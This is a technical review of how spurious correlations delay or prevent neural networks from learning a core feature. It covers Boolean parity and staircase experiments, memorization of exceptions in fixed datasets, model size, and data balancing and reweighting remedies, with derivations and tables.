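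### Parities and staircases

The network has one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units. It trains with SGD on batches of 64, with a learning rate of 0.0001, momentum of 0.5 (each update carries over half of the previous one) and no weight decay.

The core feature and the cue are both parities in one set of runs and both staircase functions in the other. A staircase function of degree d is the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x_d, with a sum of 0 counted as +1. For the bits −1, −1 and +1, the three terms are −1, +1 and +1, so the function is +1.

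On random strings, the terms of a staircase function behave like independent coin flips, and the function is their majority vote. At degree 14, each term alone agrees with the function about 60% of the time. The first term is a single bit, so a network can do better than chance almost immediately, which is impossible for a parity. The computation needed to learn a staircase therefore grows polynomially with its degree, not exponentially.

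### The rise after λ = 0.8

For both kinds of function, learning time hardly changed until λ reached about 0.8, then rose steeply. Even at λ = 0.99, the networks eventually learned the core feature. Networks with more hidden layers behaved the same way.

A network learning a parity shows almost no progress for a long time, and then its core correlation jumps. Above λ = 0.9, progress after the jump was also much slower than at lower λ. The formula for how the slowdown eases predicts this, giving a remaining slowdown of 1/(2√(λε)) once the network is confident about the core feature. This factor is only 1.25 at λ = 0.8 and 1.7 at λ = 0.9, but 5 at λ = 0.99.

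The threshold that Qiu and colleagues describe at λ = 0.8 may be an effect of the plot's scale, since a smooth curve can look like a threshold when its values cover a wide range. The predicted slowdown, 1/(4λε), equals 1/(1 − ρ²), so for weak correlations it grows only with the square of ρ. It is 4% at λ = 0.6 and 56% at λ = 0.8, but 25-fold at λ = 0.99. On a linear vertical axis that reaches 25, the rise up to λ = 0.8 takes up about 2% of the height. If the plot stopped at λ = 0.9, the same rise would take up almost a third of the height, and the curve would seem to bend much earlier.

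The bend also says very little about the exponent. The table compares the predicted slowdown with two alternatives, its square root and its square.

| Agreement λ | Square root of prediction | Prediction, 1/(4λε) | Square of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 0.95 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 28 |
| 0.99 | 5.0 | 25 | 638 |

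All three columns would look nearly flat up to λ = 0.8 on a plot that runs to 0.99. The theory therefore predicts a flat stretch followed by a steep rise, but growth much slower or faster than 1/ε would produce the same shape.

### Does the threshold need another explanation?

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations for the threshold, one of which is that the cue's initial gradient exceeds the core feature's only when λ is high enough.

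Their gradient formula gives the value of λ at which the two gradients are equal. For a 10-bit core parity in strings of 21 bits, it is

- 0.52 for a cue of 4 bits;
- 0.62 for a cue of 6 bits;
- 0.82 for a cue of 8 bits.

These values are new calculations. The formula requires an odd number of bits, but the experiments on cue complexity used 20. In the parity runs across different λ, the cue had 4 bits and the core feature had 10, so the cue should be learned faster at first for almost any λ above one half. This does not fit a threshold near 0.8.

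The other explanation is that at high λ, it is much harder for gradient descent to learn the core feature or unlearn the cue. This is probably right, but it describes the same weakening of the gradient that 4λε measures, and it predicts a smooth curve with no separate threshold.

The simplest interpretation is that these runs have no threshold. A log-log plot of learning time against λε would test this, because a power law would appear as a straight line and a real threshold as a bend. Another test would be to vary the difficulty of the cue. If the initial gradients caused the threshold, it should move to higher λ as the cue gets harder.

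### Cues that are nearly as hard as the core feature

Qiu and colleagues varied the number of bits in the cue but kept the strings at 20 bits, so the core parity was equally hard in every run apart from the cue's effect. Simpler cues caused longer delays, but even a cue almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning substantially. Learning time was a concave function of cue complexity.

A rough model explains both results. Let T₀ be the core feature's learning time without a correlation, and suppose that the network learns the cue after a share q of that time. If the core gradient then drops at once to 4λε of its original strength, the total learning time is

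T = T₀ · [q + (1 − q)/(4λε)]

| Share of T₀ needed to learn the cue, q | Slowdown at λ = 0.9 | Slowdown at λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

At λ = 0.99, a cue that takes 90% as long to learn as the core feature still more than triples that feature's learning time, because the last tenth of the learning proceeds at a twenty-fifth of the normal speed. The delay curve is concave because the time needed to learn a parity grows exponentially with its number of bits. As a result, q stays close to zero for short cues and rises quickly only when the cue is nearly as long as the core feature, so the delay is nearly constant across short cues and then falls.

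The time needed to learn a staircase cue grows more gradually with its degree, so the delay should also change more evenly. This may be why the effect of simpler cues was easier to see in the staircase runs, which also gave consistent results when repeated. Parity runs varied widely when λ was high and the cue was complex, so a single run under those conditions is weak evidence.

The rough model is flawed for staircases because the network learns parts of the cue and the core feature at the same time. The gradient therefore weakens gradually instead of dropping at a single moment.

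A network can reach a core correlation of 0.95 while its hidden layer still encodes the cue. Probes showed that the cue faded from the hidden layer with further training when λ was about 0.6 but remained at high λ, even when the loss included a penalty on large weights. This fits the cue's limiting output of ½·ln(λ/ε) once the core feature is strong, which is 0.2 at λ = 0.6 and 2.3 at λ = 0.99. The learning times therefore measure how long the core feature takes to outweigh the cue. They would be much longer if the criterion required the network to stop encoding the cue.

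### XOR simulations with more or fewer exceptions

LaBonte and Muthukumar simulate the XOR task at several minority fractions to illustrate their theory. The standard run uses 100-bit inputs, 10 hidden units, batches of 5,000 and a learning rate of 0.05.

With a minority fraction of 0.1, the cue's weights grew throughout the run and the core weights stayed small. The same phases appeared in larger simulations with 1,000-bit inputs and 100 hidden units. When the minority fraction was high enough, several units instead developed large core weights around update 500. More units did so as the fraction rose, but no run erased the cue completely.

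In a version with 50 hidden units, when exceptions were rare, the average margins of the two groups were close to equal and opposite, as the theorem's proof requires, and the network misclassified the minority examples. When exceptions were more common, the minority margin eventually became positive and the network classified both groups perfectly.

The network in the run with ε = 0.1 most likely failed to learn the core feature because the run was too short, since networks in the Boolean experiments learned it even at ε = 0.01. LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate the crossing time as the time the cue takes to settle plus the time the core weight then needs to catch up. The estimates below assume initial cue and core weights of about 0.001, which is typical for these settings.

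| Minority fraction ε | Updates for the cue to settle | Further updates until the core feature catches up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 370 | 370 | 730 |
| 0.01 | 310 | 1,690 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 320 | 11,400 | 11,700 |

At all three values of ε, a run of a few hundred updates would show only the cue growing. Observing the crossing at ε = 0.001 would take almost 60 million examples. Even these totals may be too low, because they rest on the simplified model's doubtful assumption of a shared hidden unit.

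It would also be a mistake to combine these simulations and the Boolean experiments into one curve, because their tasks and batch sizes differ. *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* (2026) found that smaller batches and larger learning rates make networks rely less on shortcuts. This effect appears to come from the noise in SGD, since gradient descent on the full dataset does not reduce reliance on the shortcut and may even increase it. The two sets of results could therefore differ because of the training procedure, even if λ were the same.

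### Copying the majority examples

In most datasets, a lower minority fraction also means fewer distinct exceptions. Nagarajan and colleagues separated the two by copying examples. They made two versions of each image in a set, one in which the cue agreed with the label and one in which it did not. This balanced dataset was the control. They then duplicated the majority examples until these outnumbered the minority examples by about ten to one.

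The two datasets differ only in their proportions. They have the same distinct exceptions, because the copies contain no new images, and the same max-margin classifier, because repeating a point does not change the geometry.

The team ran the experiment on two tasks:

- **Digits.** A fully connected network sorted 30,000 handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. The cue was an extra image channel with all its pixels on or off. The control had 60,000 examples and the skewed dataset had 330,000, which gives λ ≈ 0.91.
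- **Small photographs.** A ResNet, a standard convolutional network, sorted 5,000 distinct CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. The cue was a line in one of ten colour patterns, one for each class. The control had 50,000 examples and the skewed dataset had 455,000. (The paper gives the ratio as 10:1, but these sizes imply about 9:1.)

In both tasks, the network trained on the skewed data lost more accuracy when the cue's strength or its correlation with the label changed at test time. This is strong evidence that proportion matters even when the number of distinct exceptions stays fixed. Proportion isn't the only cause of reliance on the cue, though, because the photograph network trained on the control data was also somewhat sensitive to the coloured line, even though the line carried no information about the class.

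The experiment measures robustness, not learning time. A comparison of learning times would depend heavily on whether time is counted in updates or in passes through the dataset. At λ = 0.91, the factor 1/(4λε) predicts that the network needs about three times as many updates to learn the core feature on the skewed digit dataset as on the control. But one pass through the skewed dataset contains 5.5 times as many updates, so the theory predicts that it needs only about 0.55 times as many passes.

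Under this theory, copying majority examples can increase the number of updates needed but never the number of passes, because every exception appears once per pass in both datasets and the extra majority copies add some gradient toward the core feature.

The loss of robustness may have more to do with the ratio of cue to core feature than with a delay in recognizing digits. Some of the tests made the cue much stronger than in training, and resisting a stronger cue requires a lower ratio. In the linear model under exponential loss, that ratio takes far longer to fall than the margin on minority examples takes to become positive.

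### Images and pretrained networks

For images, Qiu and colleagues used Domino data, in which each input pairs two pictures. One showed a truck or a car and determined the label. The other was the cue, and they used three versions of it, from easiest to hardest:

- a handwritten 0 or 1;
- a handwritten 7 or 9;
- a dress or a coat.

The experiments used a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, starting from either random weights or weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With λ fixed at 0.95, harder cues reduced final performance less, as in the staircase experiments. The pretrained network was less sensitive to cue difficulty and was barely affected by increases in λ. Its predictions had a low correlation with the cue throughout training.

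The learning times from these runs are not comparable to the Boolean ones. There are only 10,000 truck and car pictures, so the network sees them repeatedly, and its core correlation stays well below 0.9. Under the 0.95 criterion, its learning time would be infinite for reasons that have little to do with the cue. A more useful criterion for such data would be the time to reach, say, 90% of the core correlation the same network achieves at λ = 0.5.

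In a harder version of the task, the core feature was cat or dog and the spurious cue was truck or car. A network trained from scratch reached a core correlation of 0.70 on balanced data, but only 0.375 at λ = 0.95. The loss is therefore 0.325 when measured from the balanced-data baseline, and would be 0.625, about twice as large, if measured from a perfect score of 1. Fitting a new output layer on balanced data raised the core correlation at λ = 0.95 from 0.375 to 0.55. The hidden layers had thus learned more about cats and dogs than the original output layer used, but still less than they did without the spurious correlation.

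On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 trained from random weights did not learn the core feature at all, while the pretrained one did, and λ again had little effect on it. The failure from random weights is poor evidence that the cue delayed learning, because Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images. That may be too few for a network to learn to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds, whatever the backgrounds. Only a comparison with balanced backgrounds could show how much of the failure the correlation explains.

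Pretraining probably helps because ImageNet contains many birds and vehicles, so the network starts with hidden units that respond to them. If these units make the core feature at least as strong as the cue, accuracy should hardly depend on λ, as in the two-input linear model.

Core correlation may also hide part of the effect because it averages over all combinations of bird and background. A network can be robust on average and still fail on the rarest combination. The pretrained network of Sagawa and colleagues, for example, still misclassified 40% of the test images in its worst group.

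### Language models

Pretraining offers less protection when the cue is stronger than the core feature. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes a language model fine-tuned to distinguish code from prose on data where all the code was in Spanish and all the prose was in English. On Spanish prose and English code, the model classified by language. It had very likely seen plenty of code and prose in pretraining, so the difference between them was probably already present in its hidden layers, but fine-tuning made the output depend on language instead.

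This experiment used complete agreement, so it gives one endpoint of the curve and no learning times. Chou and Hoang varied λ in experiments with small transformers, but only up to 0.9, and they reported the share of runs that succeeded within a fixed number of passes instead of learning times.

### What it would take to fit an exponent

Neither Qiu and colleagues nor LaBonte and Muthukumar fitted an exponent to their results. The Boolean set-up would be well suited to it, but the choice of λ could easily bias the answer. Suppose the true slowdown is exactly 1/(4λε), and someone estimates the exponent of 1/ε from two values of λ. The result would be

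- 0.49 from λ = 0.5 and 0.8;
- 0.83 from λ = 0.8 and 0.9;
- 0.96 from λ = 0.9 and 0.99.

A study limited to moderate correlations would therefore find that learning time grows much more slowly than 1/ε, even if the theory were exactly right. Plotting learning time against λε instead of ε removes this bias.

The cue also has to be very easy, because a moderately hard cue could make ordinary 1/ε growth look like the slower growth of the XOR model. Between λ = 0.9 and 0.99, the full factor predicts that learning time increases 9.1-fold. If learning the cue takes half as long as learning the core feature, the rough model above lowers this to 7-fold. The simplified XOR model predicts that the catch-up time increases only 4.6-fold, because of its extra logarithm.

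The other obstacle is the amount of computation. A parity that takes 100 epochs to learn on balanced data would take about 2,500 at λ = 0.99 and 25,000 at λ = 0.999. At 10,000 examples per epoch, a single run at λ = 0.999 would process 250 million examples, and each setting needs several runs because parity runs vary. This is feasible for a network with 100 hidden units, and a series of runs from λ = 0.9 to 0.999 with a two-bit cue should be enough to show whether learning time grows as 1/ε, its square root or its square.

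## Fixed datasets: how many contradicting examples there are, and memorization

A fixed dataset of N examples has only εN exceptions, and a large enough network can memorize them by using details unique to each photograph, such as a particular rock on a beach. The exceptions' residuals then shrink to almost nothing, and so does the gradient toward the core feature. If the network has not learned that feature by then, it may never do so.

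### A race between memorizing and learning

An extension of the earlier model based on summed residuals gives a rough idea of how many exceptions are enough. (The calculation does not come from any of the papers.) Suppose every example also has details of its own, unrelated to those of any other example, with squared length σ² in units where the core feature has length 1. Each example has a weight of 1/N in the average loss, so the network memorizes it at a rate proportional to σ²/N. Under squared loss, with the cue always at its best output, the gradient toward the core feature is then

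4λε·exp(−σ²t/N)

times its initial value without the correlation. The first part is the slowdown from the cue, and the exponential is the effect of memorization. Added up over unlimited training, this comes to 4λεN/σ². The network learns the core feature only if that total exceeds T₀, the time the feature takes to learn from fresh data without the correlation.

The table gives learning times for T₀ = 100 and σ² = 1.

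| Agreement λ | Exceptions in 10,000 | Learning time, N = 10,000 | Exceptions in 100,000 | Learning time, N = 100,000 | Learning time, fresh examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 282 | 10,000 | 278 | 278 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2,910 | 1,000 | 2,560 | 2,530 |
| 0.999 | 10 | never | 100 | 28,800 | 25,000 |

With 10 exceptions in 10,000 examples, the gradient adds up to only 40 of the 100 units needed. Reaching 100 units takes about 25 exceptions, so T(ε) becomes infinite at ε ≈ 0.0025, even though the dataset still contains exceptions.

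Increasing N at fixed λ lowers the learning time towards its value for fresh examples, but never below it. Raising λ at fixed N weakens the gradient and leaves fewer exceptions to sustain it. Two of the datasets in the table contain 100 exceptions. The network learns the core feature from both, but it needs ten times as many updates on the larger one. The number of passes through the data is almost the same for both. In this model, the number of exceptions determines whether the network ever learns the core feature, and their proportion determines how many updates that takes.

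With logistic loss, exceptions take longer to memorize because a cue at its best output gives them a margin of −6.9 at λ = 0.999. The network therefore learns the feature with T₀ = 100 even from 10 exceptions. The residuals also never quite reach zero, so features that would otherwise never be learned are learned after an exponentially long time. A feature with T₀ = 1,000 would take about 250,000 time units on fresh examples and about 170 million on the dataset with 10 exceptions.

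### Finite runs on Boolean data

Qiu and colleagues repeated their parity and staircase experiments with fixed datasets. With 20,000 examples of the parity task, many runs ended with a low core correlation, and the final result depended heavily on the random starting weights. In a set of parity runs with 40,000 examples, a high λ markedly reduced final performance, and higher λ also reduced it in the staircase experiments.

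If memorizing the exceptions competes with learning the core feature, that would explain why parity runs differ so much. A run with unlucky starting weights may memorize its exceptions before the sudden jump in core correlation and learn none of the core feature. Learning is gradual on a staircase function, so a network keeps whatever part of the core feature it has learned by the time the gradient vanishes.

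Lack of information cannot explain the failures. A parity is a linear equation in binary arithmetic, so anyone who knew the label was a parity could identify the core feature from 20 suitable examples, only one of which has to be an exception. The training sets contained a thousand times as many.

The clearest numbers come from a harder staircase task with 60,000 examples, a cue of degree 10 and a core feature of degree 14. Without the spurious correlation, the final core correlation was 0.76, so even this many examples were too few to learn the feature fully. At λ = 0.9 it was 0.56. Refitting the output layer on balanced data raised it only to 0.62, less than a third of the way back to 0.76, so most of the damage was in the hidden layers.

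This dataset had about 6,000 exceptions, which is not a small number, and in online training λ = 0.9 slows learning by a factor of at most 2.8. A modest delay can thus become a lasting loss when the data are limited. According to the model above, a dataset with agreement λ is equivalent to 4λεN balanced examples, or 21,600 in this case. A simple test would be to train on 21,600 balanced examples and check whether the core correlation ends near 0.56.

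### When the cue is the cheaper solution

Nagarajan and colleagues give a separate reason, which they call geometric skew, why a linear classifier may rely on the cue. It holds however long training lasts, whereas the race concerns speed.

Nagarajan and colleagues start from an observation about a classifier's norm, meaning the overall size of its weights. They passed images of handwritten digits through 50,000 random ReLU units and fitted max-margin classifiers to datasets of up to 6,400 examples. The more examples a classifier had to fit with a margin of at least 1, the larger its norm had to be. They do not explain this growth, but they suspect that larger datasets contain more of the rare, difficult examples.

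Let w_all be the smallest-norm weights that fit the whole dataset using only the core feature, and w_min the smallest-norm weights that fit only the exceptions. Since there are few exceptions, w_min has a much smaller norm. A classifier that uses the cue for the majority and something like w_min for the exceptions therefore has a smaller norm than w_all. The max-margin classifier has the smallest norm, so it relies on the cue.

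Write κ for the ratio of the norm of w_min to that of w_all. For a cue of size 1, Theorem 1 bounds the weight on the cue:

1 − 2√κ ≤ cue weight ≤ 1/κ − 1

The full version adds correction terms that are small when the cue or the norm of w_all is large. Its proof gives a stronger lower bound of 1 − 2κ, up to the same corrections. At κ = 0.1, the printed lower bound is 0.37, the stronger one is 0.8, and the upper bound is 9. The upper bound is useful only when κ is close to 1, where it forces the cue weight towards zero.

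Flipping the cue lowers an example's margin by twice the cue weight, so an example with a margin of exactly 1 is misclassified after the flip if the cue weight exceeds one half. The stronger bound guarantees this for κ below a quarter. Since training on logistic loss approaches the max-margin direction, unlimited training leads to this reliance on the cue instead of removing it. The learning time is therefore infinite under a criterion that requires robustness to the flip.

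If the norm grows as the square root of the number of examples, then κ = √ε, and the stronger lower bound is 0.37 at λ = 0.9, 0.80 at 0.99 and 0.94 at 0.999. These values do not depend on N, so a larger dataset with the same λ would not lower the bound. If the norm instead levelled off for large datasets, κ would rise towards 1 as N grew, and reliance on the cue would fade.

It isn't clear which of these describes neural networks, which have no simple equivalent of the max-margin norm. Nagarajan and colleagues instead measured how far the weights moved from their starting values. On CIFAR-10, this distance grew with dataset size under SGD with a fixed learning rate, but levelled off under Adam with a decaying one. They attribute the levelling off to the learning rate decay, which is plausible, but the evidence for networks remains weaker than for linear models.

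### Do larger models do worse?

A larger model can memorize more. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested whether this makes it rely more on the cue. They varied the width of a ten-layer ResNet from 1 to 96 on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the label was blond or non-blond hair and the cue was gender. On Waterbirds, they varied the number of random features on top of a fixed pretrained network from 1 to 10,000. In the main experiments, they reweighted the loss so that each combination of label and cue counted equally.

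| Dataset and model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, models that fit all the training data | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit all the training data | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error improved with model size in both cases. Reweighting increased the loss for errors on the exceptions. The small models could not memorize these examples, so they had to learn a rule that covered them.

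In a synthetic version with 3,000 examples and λ = 0.9, a small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the largest models levelled off at around 55%. Large models did best when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the cue with noise, and also when λ was 0.5. This is good evidence that larger models did worse because of the cue and not because of overfitting in general.

Their explanation is that training favours the solution that memorizes the fewest examples, and they prove a version of this for a linear model with many noise inputs. A classifier that uses the cue has to memorize only the exceptions, so its squared norm is at most a constant plus a term proportional to εN. The squared norm of a classifier that uses the core feature is at least a constant times N. When exceptions are rare enough, using the cue gives the smaller norm, and the max-margin classifier then misclassifies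 at least two thirds of new examples in its worst group. The theorem requires λ to be at least 1 − 1/2001 and at least 100 exceptions, which implies more than 200,000 examples.

The second bound depends on the core feature being noisy. With the smallest amount of noise the theorem allows, the core feature points to the wrong label in about 16% of examples, and a classifier that ignores the cue has to memorize those examples whether or not they are exceptions. If the core feature were always right and equally clear, the classifier wouldn't need to memorize any examples, and this argument would fail.

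Later papers disagree less about model size than they seem to. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet and VGG image networks and the language model BERT in the ordinary way, without group labels. Larger models never did worse on the worst group and sometimes did better. Larger pretrained models consistently improved on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion in a theoretical regression model with two groups.

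Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models had worse worst-group error when trained with reweighting. In their runs with ordinary training, this error was high at every model size (above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds), so there was little good performance for a larger model to lose. A larger model mainly removes the benefit of reweighting. Pham and colleagues' results also suggest that a large pretrained model's better features can matter more than its extra capacity to memorize.

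### What happens to the memorized exceptions

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolate the effect of memorization by training a linear classifier with and without the example-specific noise inputs that make memorization possible. Both runs used λ = 0.9 and a cue scaled up by a factor of five. Without the noise, the classifier first learned the cue, then shifted to the core feature and eventually classified new exceptions correctly. With the noise, it memorized the exceptions and never shifted, as in the similar experiment by Puli and colleagues. Since the cue was equally strong in both runs, the correlation alone did not cause the failure to shift to the core feature.

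They also state a theorem in which the classifier fits every training example but follows the cue on every new one. One condition is that the number of noise inputs, d, is far above log N, which makes any two noise vectors nearly perpendicular. This seems too weak, because a linear classifier with far fewer inputs than exceptions cannot be right on almost all the exceptions it has seen and wrong on almost all new ones. The theorem should also require d to be at least comparable to the number of exceptions.

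Evidence from trained image networks fits this account. Bayat and colleagues estimated how much the network's confidence in each Waterbirds training photograph depended on having trained on it. The dependence was stronger for exceptions than for majority examples. *FairDropout* (2025) reports a large gap between training and test accuracy on the smallest group in CelebA, blond men, who make up 1% of the training set. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that a small set of neurons was critical for accuracy on minority training examples but had little influence on majority ones. The memorized exceptions therefore seem to occupy a small, separate part of the network.

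Bayat and colleagues propose memorization-aware training (MAT) as a remedy. Two auxiliary networks each train on half of the data and predict the labels of the other half. Neither can have memorized the examples it predicts, so on exceptions both tend to follow the cue and get the label wrong. The main network then trains with the logarithm of these calibrated predicted probabilities added to its outputs. MAT reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training, and 90.5% on CelebA, compared with 47.2%.

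MAT probably works because the added term already supplies the cue's prediction, so learning the cue would do little to reduce the main network's loss. This does not restore the gradient toward the core feature, which still starts at 4λε if the auxiliary predictions follow the cue perfectly. A fixed addition to the outputs also does not change the max-margin classifier that a linear model eventually approaches. The benefit should therefore depend on stopping in time, and MAT does stop early, when worst-group accuracy on validation data no longer improves.

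### Number or proportion?

In many experiments, the number of exceptions and their proportion change together, so their effects cannot be separated. Sagawa and colleagues, for example, varied λ while keeping the synthetic dataset at 3,000 examples. *Causal Effect Regularization* (2023) uses another common design, which fixes the number of majority examples and removes exceptions. With 10,000 majority examples, that leaves about 1,110 exceptions at λ = 0.9 and 101 at λ = 0.99.

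Changing only the number of examples does affect accuracy. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), which reports results for coloured digits with the strength of the correlation held fixed, going from 500 to 2,000 training examples raised the accuracy of ordinary training on shifted test data from 69% to 90%. A classifier trained on grey digits, which have no colour cue, improved from 82% to 93%, so the gap between the two shrank from 13 percentage points to 3. Most of the gap at 500 examples therefore came from having too little data for that level of correlation.

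The proportion of exceptions also matters, as the duplication experiment of Nagarajan and colleagues showed with a fixed set of distinct exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues changed the proportion in the opposite direction, raising it by discarding examples at random until all four groups were the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with more than 50% for ordinary training on the full dataset. Discarding examples also equalized the numbers of blond and non-blond faces, which may account for some of the difference. But the lower error is hard to explain if only the number of exceptions matters, since the full dataset contained every exception in the subset.

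The two sets of results are compatible if majority examples differ in how costly they are to fit with the core feature. Take the two-input linear model with a perfect core feature and a cue of size B, and add private details of squared length σ² to each example. If the majority is too large to memorize, the max-margin classifier gives it a margin of 1 using the two features. An exception then needs a memorized contribution of twice the cue's output. Minimizing the total norm shows that the cue outweighs the core feature when the number of exceptions is below

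(σ²/4)·(1 − 1/B²)

This result is also new. For B = 2 and σ² = 500, the threshold is about 94 exceptions, whether the majority has ten thousand examples or ten million. When the core feature is perfectly predictive and as clear as the spurious one, only the number of exceptions matters.

This changes when the core feature is sometimes noisy or hard to see. Each additional majority example may be one that the cue fits easily and the core feature does not, so a larger majority pushes the model toward the cue even if the number of exceptions stays the same. Sagawa and colleagues' theory describes this situation, and norms that keep growing with the dataset have the same effect. Real photographs probably lie in between. For example, a cow half hidden behind a fence is easier to recognize by its pasture, and a large dataset has many such images.

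### Generalizing long after the fit

A network that has memorized its exceptions may still learn the core feature much later. This would resemble grokking, where test accuracy rises long after the network has fitted its training data. In the model from *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, which has no spurious cue, grokking can occur even without weight decay. When the dataset is near the largest size that a model can fit perfectly, leftover weight on irrelevant inputs can delay or prevent high test accuracy, even after the core weight has almost reached its target.

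Whether a late recovery is possible should depend on whether the network first learns the core feature or memorizes the exceptions, and on which solution has the smaller norm. If the network memorizes the exceptions first but the core feature gives the smaller norm, more training can still slowly move the network towards the core feature. Weight decay does this by shrinking the memorized contributions, which keeps the exceptions' residuals above zero. Logistic loss has a weaker effect, because the direction of a linear classifier's weights keeps drifting towards the max-margin solution. If memorizing the exceptions also gives the smaller norm, both effects favour the cue and more training makes no difference.

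In the linear model with B = 2 and σ² = 500, a classifier with 200 exceptions could therefore recover late, while one with 50 could not. Once a network has stopped improving, both cases show perfect training accuracy and poor accuracy on new exceptions. One way to tell them apart is to continue training with weight decay far beyond the point where the network fits its data.

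## Interventions that change how much the contradicting examples count

Remedies for spurious correlations can test whether small residuals cause the delay. If they do, giving the contradicting examples more weight or discarding majority examples should shorten the delay by a predictable amount.

### What balancing does to the slowdown

If every batch contains equal numbers of majority and minority examples from the start of training, then λ = 0.5, so the slowdown factor 4λ(1 − λ) equals 1 and there is no delay. The cue also gets no head start. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* that, for a small convolutional network, the cue's initial gradient is zero on balanced data because the two groups push its weight equally hard in opposite directions.

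Now suppose the batches become balanced only after the network has learned the cue. In the analysis by Qiu and colleagues, the residuals at that point are ε on majority examples and λ on minority examples. The total pull toward the core feature is then

ordinary batches: λ × ε + ε × λ = 2λε

balanced batches: ½ × ε + ½ × λ = ½

The second value is the same as with no correlation. At λ = 0.99, the core gradient becomes 25 times as large before the network has unlearned anything. Substituting balanced batches into the published proof also gives a second term, of size ρ/2, that pushes the output away from the cue. As the network unlearns the cue, the core gradient stays at ½ because the residuals at margins of +s and −s always add to 1. Late balancing should therefore work almost as well as early balancing, apart from the training time already spent and the hidden units already devoted to the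 cue.

Partial balancing can give most of the benefit of full balancing. At λ = 0.99, counting each exception ten times reduces the slowdown from 25 to 3.

Qiu and colleagues' experiments confirm the push against the cue. They retrained only the output layer of networks that had already learned both features. On the parity task, the average output weight of core units was initially 1.6 times that of cue units. Retraining on balanced data raised this ratio to 57, while retraining on the original data raised it only to 3.6. Because the hidden layers stayed frozen, this experiment doesn't test the core gradient.

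Balancing reduces the number of updates more than it reduces the amount of data needed. If exceptions arrive at rate ε, filling half of every batch with them requires drawing 1/(2ε) times as many examples and discarding most of the majority. At λ = 0.99, this is 50 times as many, compared with 25 times for ordinary training, which uses every example it draws. Upweighting the exceptions instead restores the average gradient but multiplies its variance by 1/(4λε), so when gradient noise limits learning, the network again needs 25 times as many examples.

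A direct test would be to train networks at several values of λ, balance the batches once the networks have learned the cue, and count the updates from then until the core correlation reaches 0.95. That count should be the same at every λ. None of the studies discussed here ran this test, and most report only final accuracy.

### Balancing the standard datasets

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary training with several simple forms of balancing on two image and two text datasets. All networks were pretrained, and each method was tried with 50 random hyperparameter settings. The table shows test accuracy on the worst group, in percent.

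| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Classes balanced by resampling | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Groups balanced by resampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Groups balanced by discarding | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

Balancing the groups helped on all four datasets, but this is weak evidence about the slowdown. CelebA has almost no slowdown to remove. According to the paper's group counts, only 55% of its images are blond women or non-blond men, the combinations that gender predicts, and at λ = 0.55 the factor 4λε is 0.99. Balancing the classes also improved accuracy on CelebA, even though it raises λ to 0.71. The gain probably comes from giving more weight to blond people in general and to blond men in particular.

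*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group* (2023) also found that class balance has a large effect. Retraining the output layer on class-balanced data achieved 94% of the worst-group accuracy that a standard method reaches with group-balanced data, compared with 76% without class balancing. On Waterbirds, λ is 0.95 in both classes, so class balancing leaves it unchanged, and the gain in the table was less than one percentage point.

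### Why reweighting fades

Balancing the data by reweighting examples or by discarding them gives the same λ, but the two methods can produce different classifiers. Idrissi and colleagues showed this with a linear model at λ = 0.9, a cue four times as large as the core feature, and 1,200 noise inputs. Discarding majority examples led the model to learn the core feature. Reweighting did too, but only with careful early stopping, because worst-group accuracy fell as training continued.

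Byrd and Lipton (2018) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that the effect of weighting also fades without a spurious cue. They trained convolutional networks to distinguish cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected the predictions early on, but most of the effect had disappeared after 1,000 epochs. By then, networks trained with different class weights made the same predictions about as often as networks with different random starting values. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, found the same pattern.

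Their explanation is that a linear model approaches the max-margin classifier in long training, and this classifier depends on where the training points lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account based on gradient descent's bias toward this classifier. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes theory in which weights still matter when training stops after finitely many steps, through the margin and the balance between training and target data.

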